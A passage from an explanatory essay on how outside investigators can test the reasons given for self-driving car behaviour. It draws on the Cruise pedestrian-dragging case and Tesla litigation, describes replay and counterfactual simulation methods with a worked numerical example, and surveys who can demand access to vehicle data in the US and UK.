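Shortly after midnight, Cruise's communications team drafted a statement saying the car had come to a complete stop immediately after the impact. According to Quinn Emanuel, the team did not yet know this was untrue. At 3:45 a.m. a senior engineer told colleagues that the car had moved again. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed regulators later that day. In those meetings staff played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that showed it. They did not mention the dragging aloud, and connection problems probably kept some officials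 from seeing the whole video clearly.

The crash reports that Cruise had to file with NHTSA are easier to assess because they were supposed to cover what happened after the impact. NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2024) records that Cruise's one-day and ten-day reports both omitted the dragging, although the agency had received the video on the first day. Cruise first described the dragging in an updated report a month after the crash, and it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

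Accounts still differ on how much of the video Cruise showed state officials. The California DMV, which licenses driverless cars, suspended Cruise's permits partly because the company had not disclosed the second movement at their meeting. Cruise told CalMatters (2023) that it had shown the complete video several times, but the California Highway Patrol supported the DMV's account. Quinn Emanuel's forensic review did not establish for certain which video Cruise had played.

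In January 2024 Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not show that Cruise had deliberately misled regulators. The firm had not interviewed any of the officials. Smith (2024) points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the firm's clients included both Cruise and General Motors. Quinn Emanuel's report contains nothing about General Motors' internal discussions.

Ten months later Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The U.S. Attorney's Office announced the agreement in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise agreed to pay $500,000, and prosecutors will not take the case further if it keeps to the terms. A company may settle for several reasons, so its admission is weaker evidence than a finding after a trial,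 but much stronger than the conclusion of its own lawyers.

Cruise explained the technical cause more accurately, but incompletely. In November 2023 it recalled the software in 950 vehicles. NHTSA quotes Cruise's explanation that the collision detection subsystem could make a car pull over when it should stay still, for instance after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground. Exponent's report, finished five weeks later, supports this explanation and adds the map error.

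Outsiders cannot check Exponent's work in full. Exponent relied on data, documents and interviews that Cruise provided, and it inspected the records with a tool that Cruise had developed. Much of the section on how the software perceived the scene and planned its movements is blacked out in the public version of the report. A reader can follow the argument about the two errors but cannot confirm from the original data that the software recorded a side impact.

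### A dispute over Tesla's crash data

Access to data was also central to *Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit that went to trial in Miami in 2025. It concerned Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that leaves the person at the wheel responsible for the driving. In 2019, while the driver was reaching for his phone, a Tesla with Autopilot switched on ran through a T-junction in Florida and hit a parked SUV, killing one person standing nearby and seriously injuring another.

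The car had sent Tesla a record of the crash, but the company said it could not find the record. The plaintiffs' experts recovered the data from the car's computer. The jury held Tesla one-third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, a verdict that Tesla contested.

Such data are less conclusive about why the car did not brake. The driver had his foot on the accelerator, and Tesla argued that this had overridden the system. To test that argument, an engineer would have to run the same software on the same inputs except for the pressure on the pedal. The jury had to divide responsibility between Tesla and the driver, which it could do without identifying every reason for the car's behaviour.

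### What the modules made visible

The Uber and Cruise reconstructions depended on modular software. Each module produced a result that investigators could read, such as a label, a predicted path or the side of an impact. If they also knew how the software used that result, they could work out what the car would have done with a different one. This is how Exponent concluded that the error about the pedestrian's position helped cause the Cruise car's second movement, and that the failure to recognise her did not.

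This method does not work inside a module that learned its behaviour from data. About eight seconds before the Cruise car hit the pedestrian, she stepped into the crosswalk ahead of it. While she was crossing its lane, the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph. Koopman argues that this is inconsistent with California law, which requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take other action to protect that person. The car sped up because its software had correctly predicted that she would be out of the way in time.

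The car therefore accelerated because of the prediction. The record includes that prediction but not the reasons for it. Exponent describes the predictor as an "end-to-end deep learning-based" model, so no written rule connects her walking speed or direction to the path it predicted.

If a single network had driven Uber's car from sensor data to trajectory, investigators would have had images of a woman crossing the road and a planned path that continued towards her. The record would probably not have shown that the software had mistaken her for a stationary bicycle, or that it had discarded her earlier positions.

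## How can an outsider test a stated reason after the event?

When a single network drove the car and left no labels or predicted paths to read, an investigator can still rerun the network on the inputs the car recorded. Engineers call this replay. The investigator can change one thing in those inputs, such as the pedestrian, and see whether the car would still have planned to brake.

### An audit in seven steps

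An outsider, such as a crash investigator or an expert working for a court, could test a stated reason as follows:

1. Identify the exact software version that was driving, and compare its digital fingerprint with one that the maker gave a regulator before the event.
2. Run it on the recorded inputs with the original random seed. If the result differs from the trajectory in the log, either the record is incomplete or the software is not the same, and the auditor should find out which before going on.
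3. Turn the stated reason into a prediction with a number in it. "The car braked for the pedestrian" might become "without her, it will plan at most half as much braking".
4. Change the factor that the stated reason cites, and leave everything else as it was.
5. Change rival factors in the same way, such as the ego history, the vehicle ahead or the crosswalk markings.
6. Run every version with many random seeds, and compare the effects with the ordinary differences between runs of the unaltered scene.
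7. Report what the test could not reach, such as a sensor whose data the car did not save.

The tester has to make the prediction before seeing the results, because almost any change in the trajectory can look like confirmation to someone who already believes the reason.

If the record lacks the random seed, *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026), a paper on software agents rather than cars, accepts a stated limit on how much the results vary. But a tester cannot alter a condition that nobody recorded, such as an unlogged command from remote staff.

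### A worked case

Suppose a robotaxi brakes while a pedestrian stands at the kerb, and its maker says it braked for her. One second after the braking began, the car has slowed from 12 to 10 metres per second, and its network plans to keep braking at 2.0 metres per second squared. An auditor replays this moment in four versions: unaltered, with the pedestrian erased from every image, with the car's record of its own motion changed to show a steady 10 metres per second, and with both changes together.

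In this invented case, the clearest possible results would be these, with planned braking in metres per second squared:

| Pedestrian erased | Steady history | Both changes | What it would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.1 | The car was braking for the pedestrian |
| 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | The car was braking because it was already slowing |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | The car needed both the pedestrian and the earlier slowing |
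| 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.1 | Either was enough by itself |
| 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | Neither mattered, so the auditor should look for another cause |

Real results would probably be less tidy. Suppose that the auditor runs each version 200 times and adds a control, in which the editing software redraws an empty patch of pavement as large as the pedestrian:

| Version | Average planned braking |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 2.0 |
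| Empty patch redrawn | 1.9 |
| Pedestrian erased | 1.7 |
| Steady history | 0.5 |
| Pedestrian erased and steady history | 0.2 |

Redrawing the empty patch reduced the braking by 0.1, to 1.9, so editing the image has a small effect in itself. The pedestrian's effect should therefore be measured from the redrawn patch, which makes it 1.9 − 1.7 = 0.2. Altering the history had an effect of 1.5, but that change also needs a control, such as a history with slightly different speeds that still shows the car slowing.

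To judge whether 0.2 could be chance, the auditor needs to know how much the runs vary. If the planned braking typically differs from its average by s = 0.4, the standard error of the difference between two averages of n runs is

s · √(2/n) = 0.4 · √(2/200) = 0.04

The pedestrian's effect is five times the standard error, so it is almost certainly real. With only one run of each version, the standard error would have been 0.57, and the auditor could not have told the effect from chance.

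A real effect may still be too small to support the stated reason. The maker's claim implied that the braking would fall by at least half without the pedestrian, but it fell by only about a tenth. With 20,000 runs of each version, even an effect of 0.02 would be distinguishable from chance, though it would be too small to count as braking for a pedestrian. *Counterfactual Sensitivity Is Not Repairability* (2026) reports a related problem in a system that answers questions about videos. More replays measured the effect of a change more precisely but weakened a decision rule that used zero as its threshold. An auditor should therefore decide in advance how large an effect must be to support the stated reason.

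The maker's explanation looks false so far, but the pedestrian may have caused the slowing that now appears in the ego history. The auditor therefore has to repeat the test one second earlier, when the braking began and the history still showed a steady 12 metres per second. If the network's planned braking is 1.8 with the pedestrian and only 0.1 without her, she started the braking. In that case, the maker's statement is true of the manoeuvre as a whole, even though the network later kept braking mainly because the car was already slowing. If the planned braking is still 1.7 without her, something else started it and the statement is false.

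Averages can also hide the role of chance. Suppose the network brakes in 60 of 200 unaltered runs, and in 2 of 200 runs with the pedestrian removed. The pedestrian raised the probability of braking from 1% to 30%, so she is a real reason for it. But if the same software had run again with her still there, the car would probably not have braked.

An auditor has to overwrite the car's written explanations only if the maker says that the written reasoning controls the car.

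### Simulating how the scene could have gone

Replaying a single decision works less well for manoeuvres that depend on what other people do over several seconds. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called CEMA that simulates the whole scene. In the paper's main example, another vehicle cuts in front of a self-driving car and slows down, and the self-driving car changes lanes. CEMA rolls the scene back to before the lane change and simulates 100 ways it could have continued, giving the other vehicles different goals and movements. It records whether the self-driving car changes lanes in each simulation.

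Suppose the other vehicle slows down in 40 of the 100 simulations, and the car changes lanes in 36 of those 40 (90%) but in only 6 of the other 60 (10%). The slowing is then a likely cause of the lane change. CEMA makes this comparison for many features at once with a simple statistical model and ranks the features by their weight in it.

It also looks for the car's purpose by comparing the planner's rewards, such as a short journey and a smooth ride:

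effect on a reward = average with the lane change − average without it

In the example, journey time differed most. CEMA's answers were that changing lanes would shorten the journey and that the other vehicle was slower and decelerating.

CEMA's answers agreed with experts' explanations in all four test scenarios. It still found the main causes when Gyevnar and colleagues raised the number of vehicles in one scenario to 20, which gave it 180 features to choose from. But CEMA relies on correlations, so it can confuse features that usually occur together. The vehicle in the example slowed down because it was about to turn right. To find out whether the slowing or the turn affected the car's decision, an auditor would have to simulate a vehicle that slowed down but went straight on.

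The experiments also used a planner that chooses among named manoeuvres, such as "change left" and "stop", and a simulator that supplied exact positions. For an end-to-end network, the simulator would have to produce convincing camera images as well.

Someone also has to choose the right alternatives to test. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives some that an expert might try in a traffic case, such as a slower car or a pedestrian who was visible earlier, and warns that this approach places a heavy burden on the expert. In a newer system called AXIS, a language model chooses the experiments. It can instruct a driving simulator to add or remove a vehicle, or to make a vehicle turn at a given moment, then use the results to run further queries and write an explanation (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025, *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent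 Behaviour*).

Across ten scenarios and five language models, AXIS raised the perceived correctness of the explanations by at least 7.7%. Another language model judged the correctness, so the gain partly reflects how plausible the explanations sounded. An auditor who used AXIS should keep the simulation results as evidence and treat the written summary as another stated reason.

### Cross-examining the program

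Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023), in *'Put the Car on the Stand'*, show why an auditor should ask about situations that never happened. In their example, a self-driving car detects another car signalling a right turn. It enters the junction without priority, the other car goes straight on, and they collide. Three programs could have produced this crash. A reasonable one would have entered because the signal indicated that the other car would turn, an impatient one would have entered regardless of the risk, and a pathological one would have entered to cause a collision.

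The reasonable and pathological cars would give exactly the same explanation, that moving forward would probably not cause a crash and would bring the car closer to its goal. Two questions tell all three apart:

| | Could a different signal have made it stay put? | If it had arrived first and the other car was not signalling, would it have waited? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | Yes | No |
| Impatient | No | No |
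| Pathological | No | Yes, to lure the other car into its path |

Judson and colleagues answer such questions by translating the program into logic and giving it to a solver, which is software that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. The solver can cover every position of the other car within a chosen range, whereas 200 replays cover only 200 cases. It can also distinguish what the car might have done in some of those positions from what it would have done in all of them.

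This method gives stronger evidence than replay, but it requires access to the program, and the computation involved limits the size of program the solver can handle. Judson and colleagues demonstrated it on a small simulated driving agent. They write that "while the human can lie, the car cannot", but the company can still supply the wrong program, so an audit has to begin by confirming the software version.

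### Checking the driving against the Highway Code

An outsider without access to the car's program can still test whether the car obeyed the rules its maker says it follows. *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking* (Harper, Chance and colleagues, 2021) turns parts of the UK Highway Code into questions that a database can answer from recorded positions and speeds. For the rule "Make sure the road is sufficiently clear ahead", the check compares the distance to the oncoming vehicle with the distance the overtaking car needs, at the moment the overtaking car crosses the centre line.

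They tested this check on three simulated runs in which a car overtook a parked vehicle at 25 mph. The car followed the same path each time, and only the oncoming vehicle's starting point changed. The space the car needed depended on how sharply it intended to overtake:

| Distance to oncoming vehicle | What happened | Relaxed style | Medium style | Aggressive style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76 m | Safe pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
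| 58 m | Missed by less than a metre | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 36 m | Collision | Fail | Fail | Fail |

At 58 metres, the result of the check depends on the car's plan, which an outside observer may not know. Harper and colleagues suggest assuming the most cautious driving style when the plan is unknown, but then the check will also reject some safe overtakes.

For other rules, measuring the car's movements is not enough. Under the Highway Code, drivers should glance into the blind spot before pulling out, and should not assume they can simply follow an overtaking vehicle. Harper and colleagues conclude that such rules concern what a driver perceives and decides, so a tester needs information from inside the car's software. They suggest that the car should report what it perceived and how it chose its action. That report would be another stated reason, which someone would have to check against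 the software.

### What each level of access can prove

| Access | What it can prove | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | The car broke a rule or did not do what its maker claimed | Why it did so |
| Logs | The stated reason conflicts with what the software had detected, or with who was in control | In an end-to-end network, what the car would have done otherwise |
| Replay | Changing the cited factor changes the planned manoeuvre | How the network used that factor |
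| Code and full weights | Whether the written text or an internal signal affects the plan | Anything the car did not record |

An outsider can prove more from behaviour alone by controlling the situation. On a test track, they could drive the car past the same spot 100 times and push a dummy pedestrian into the road on 50 randomly chosen passes. If the car brakes on those 50 and on no others, the dummy caused the braking. This shows how that software version responds there, but not why another car braked in traffic last month.

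A repair can also test a stated cause, because the behaviour should stop if the company has identified the fault correctly and fixed it. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that US regulators are investigating whether a Waymo software fix worked, because reports of its robotaxis illegally passing stopped school buses continued. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo said the fix was in all its cars. This suggests that the diagnosis or the repair was incomplete. The fix may still have helped, because a growing fleet meets more school buses, so a fair comparison would need the rate of illegal passes per encounter.

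Logs can settle some disputes without a replay. In June 2026 a Tesla crashed into a house and killed a woman. Federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, according to the Associated Press article *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). That is good evidence that the driver made the car speed up, but it does not explain any decision by the software.

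Replay gives more direct evidence about reasons, but a flawed edit can make the pedestrian seem less or more important than she was. If the editor removes her but leaves her shadow on the road, the network may brake for the shadow, and the auditor will wrongly conclude that she did not matter. If removing her also smudges the crosswalk stripes beneath her feet, the network may stop braking because the stripes are gone, and she will seem to have been the reason it braked. Besides redrawing an empty patch, the auditor can check for these errors by repeating the edit with a second tool, or by putting a different pedestrian in the same place to see whether the braking returns.

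Simulators add errors of their own. When Chembu and colleagues constructed 1,177 trajectories for altered versions of recorded scenes, 177 (15%) failed a final check for problems such as near collisions. Once the simulated car follows its new plan, the simulator can only estimate how other road users would react, so the first replayed decision is usually better evidence than the car's behavior ten seconds into a simulation.

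### Who can demand access in late 2026?

In the United States, the NTSB can subpoena evidence after a crash, and it obtained Uber's internal data after the death in Tempe. NHTSA can demand information from manufacturers, which certify their own vehicles. NHTSA opened an inquiry (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026) into the technical data behind Tesla's decision to certify the Cybercab, a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals. The inquiry concerns compliance with vehicle standards, not the reasons for any manoeuvre.

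Authorities that approve vehicles before sale can ask for evidence in advance. UN Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to update software in a controlled and auditable way. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* explains that assessors examine the manufacturer's documented processes and interview its staff. Such an audit could help establish which software version a car was running, but it covers how the company manages updates and does not test the car's individual decisions.

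Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* goes further. It provides for government inspectors who investigate incidents, including some that cause no damage but could have. An inspector may:

- require anyone to provide information, and forbid them to alter evidence
- search premises, normally with a warrant, and operate computers there
- copy or seize what they find
- bring experts, and require people on the premises to help them understand the evidence

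Anyone who obstructs an inspector, or knowingly or recklessly gives one false information, can face up to two years in prison. The Act does not mention replay, but inspectors' powers to use computers, bring experts and demand help could allow it. Nobody has yet tested how far those powers extend.

They are also unlikely to be usable in December 2026. The section on the inspectors' purpose was not in force when the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* became law, according to the Act's published text. In July 2026 the government had still not responded to the evidence it had gathered on incident investigation, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). The law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*).

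The inspectors will look for causes, not assign blame. A separate regulator will decide on penalties. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets that regulator demand information and interviews from the companies it regulates and search their premises under a warrant. The Department for Transport plans to prevent the regulator from obtaining the inspectors' evidence. The department is also asking how inspectors could get evidence held abroad, which will matter if a foreign developer keeps its logs and network weights on servers in its own country.

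Cities may have some influence before a service starts. No driverless passenger service had launched in Europe by October 2026, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026). Operators in London will need Transport for London's consent, and the committee wants Transport for London's guidance to require clear plans for sharing data.

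Courts can order a company to give evidence to the other side in a lawsuit. An injured person can then hire an expert to examine it, as the plaintiffs did in the Florida case against Tesla. But somebody has to bring a case and pay for the expert, so lawsuits are of little use for a sudden stop that hurt nobody. British courts may also be unable to rely on the inspectors' reports and evidence, because the Act leaves the rules on when courts may use them to later regulations.

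### Should makers have to open their software?

Makers have reason to resist full disclosure because it could compromise the privacy of people in the recordings and let competitors easily copy a trained network that was expensive to develop. Slaughter and May's *Shaping the future of automated vehicles* reports that the British government is considering giving insurers wider access to vehicle data, while manufacturers want any sharing to be proportionate. Confidentiality can also help investigators. The Department for Transport wants a no-blame culture like aviation's, in which people report mistakes more openly because the purpose is to learn from them.

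Critics reply that a company should not control the evidence about its own crash. The law firm DAC Beachcroft supports the British insurance industry's call for mandatory, standardised data sharing by manufacturers. Insurers have a financial interest in this data, which would help them recover costs from manufacturers. Their argument is still sound, because an injured person needs evidence held by the manufacturer to challenge a stated reason. Cruise's failure to tell regulators that its car had dragged a pedestrian also shows the risk of relying on companies to volunteer what they know.

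Secrecy is a much better reason to refuse to publish a network than to refuse a supervised replay. The maker could keep the weights on its own computers while an independent auditor supplied the altered scenes and received only the planned trajectories. The auditor could mix in irrelevant edits so that the maker wouldn't know which results mattered. The 1,000 runs that the worked case needs for each moment would take only about three minutes at 190 milliseconds each, the slower of NVIDIA's figures for its compact Alpamayo model. Preparing convincing images would take far longer. The auditor would also have to watch the network being loaded and check its fingerprint, since the maker could otherwise run a different version.
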